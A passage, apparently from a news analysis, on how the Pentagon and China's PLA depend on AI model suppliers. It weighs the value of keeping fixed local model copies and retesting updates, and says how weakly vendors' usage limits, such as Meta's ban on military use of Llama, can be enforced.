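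Changing suppliers only partly solves the Pentagon's problem, because OpenAI can also change its models, even if it accepts every lawful use. The department would be better protected if it kept a fixed copy of each model on its own computers and retested every update before installing it, but that would be hard to do under a 30-day deadline. Anthropic's limits were also an incomplete safeguard. They covered autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the analyst who asked about the Chinese ship was doing neither.

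The PLA avoids some of this dependence by using models that it can download. It rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025, according to Haver, and DeepSeek can't withdraw a copy that already runs on a military computer. The copy also stays the same until the PLA changes it, so test results remain valid for longer. But downloading also makes a company's limits on use hard to enforce. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use, but the Chinese researchers built their military model from it anyway.
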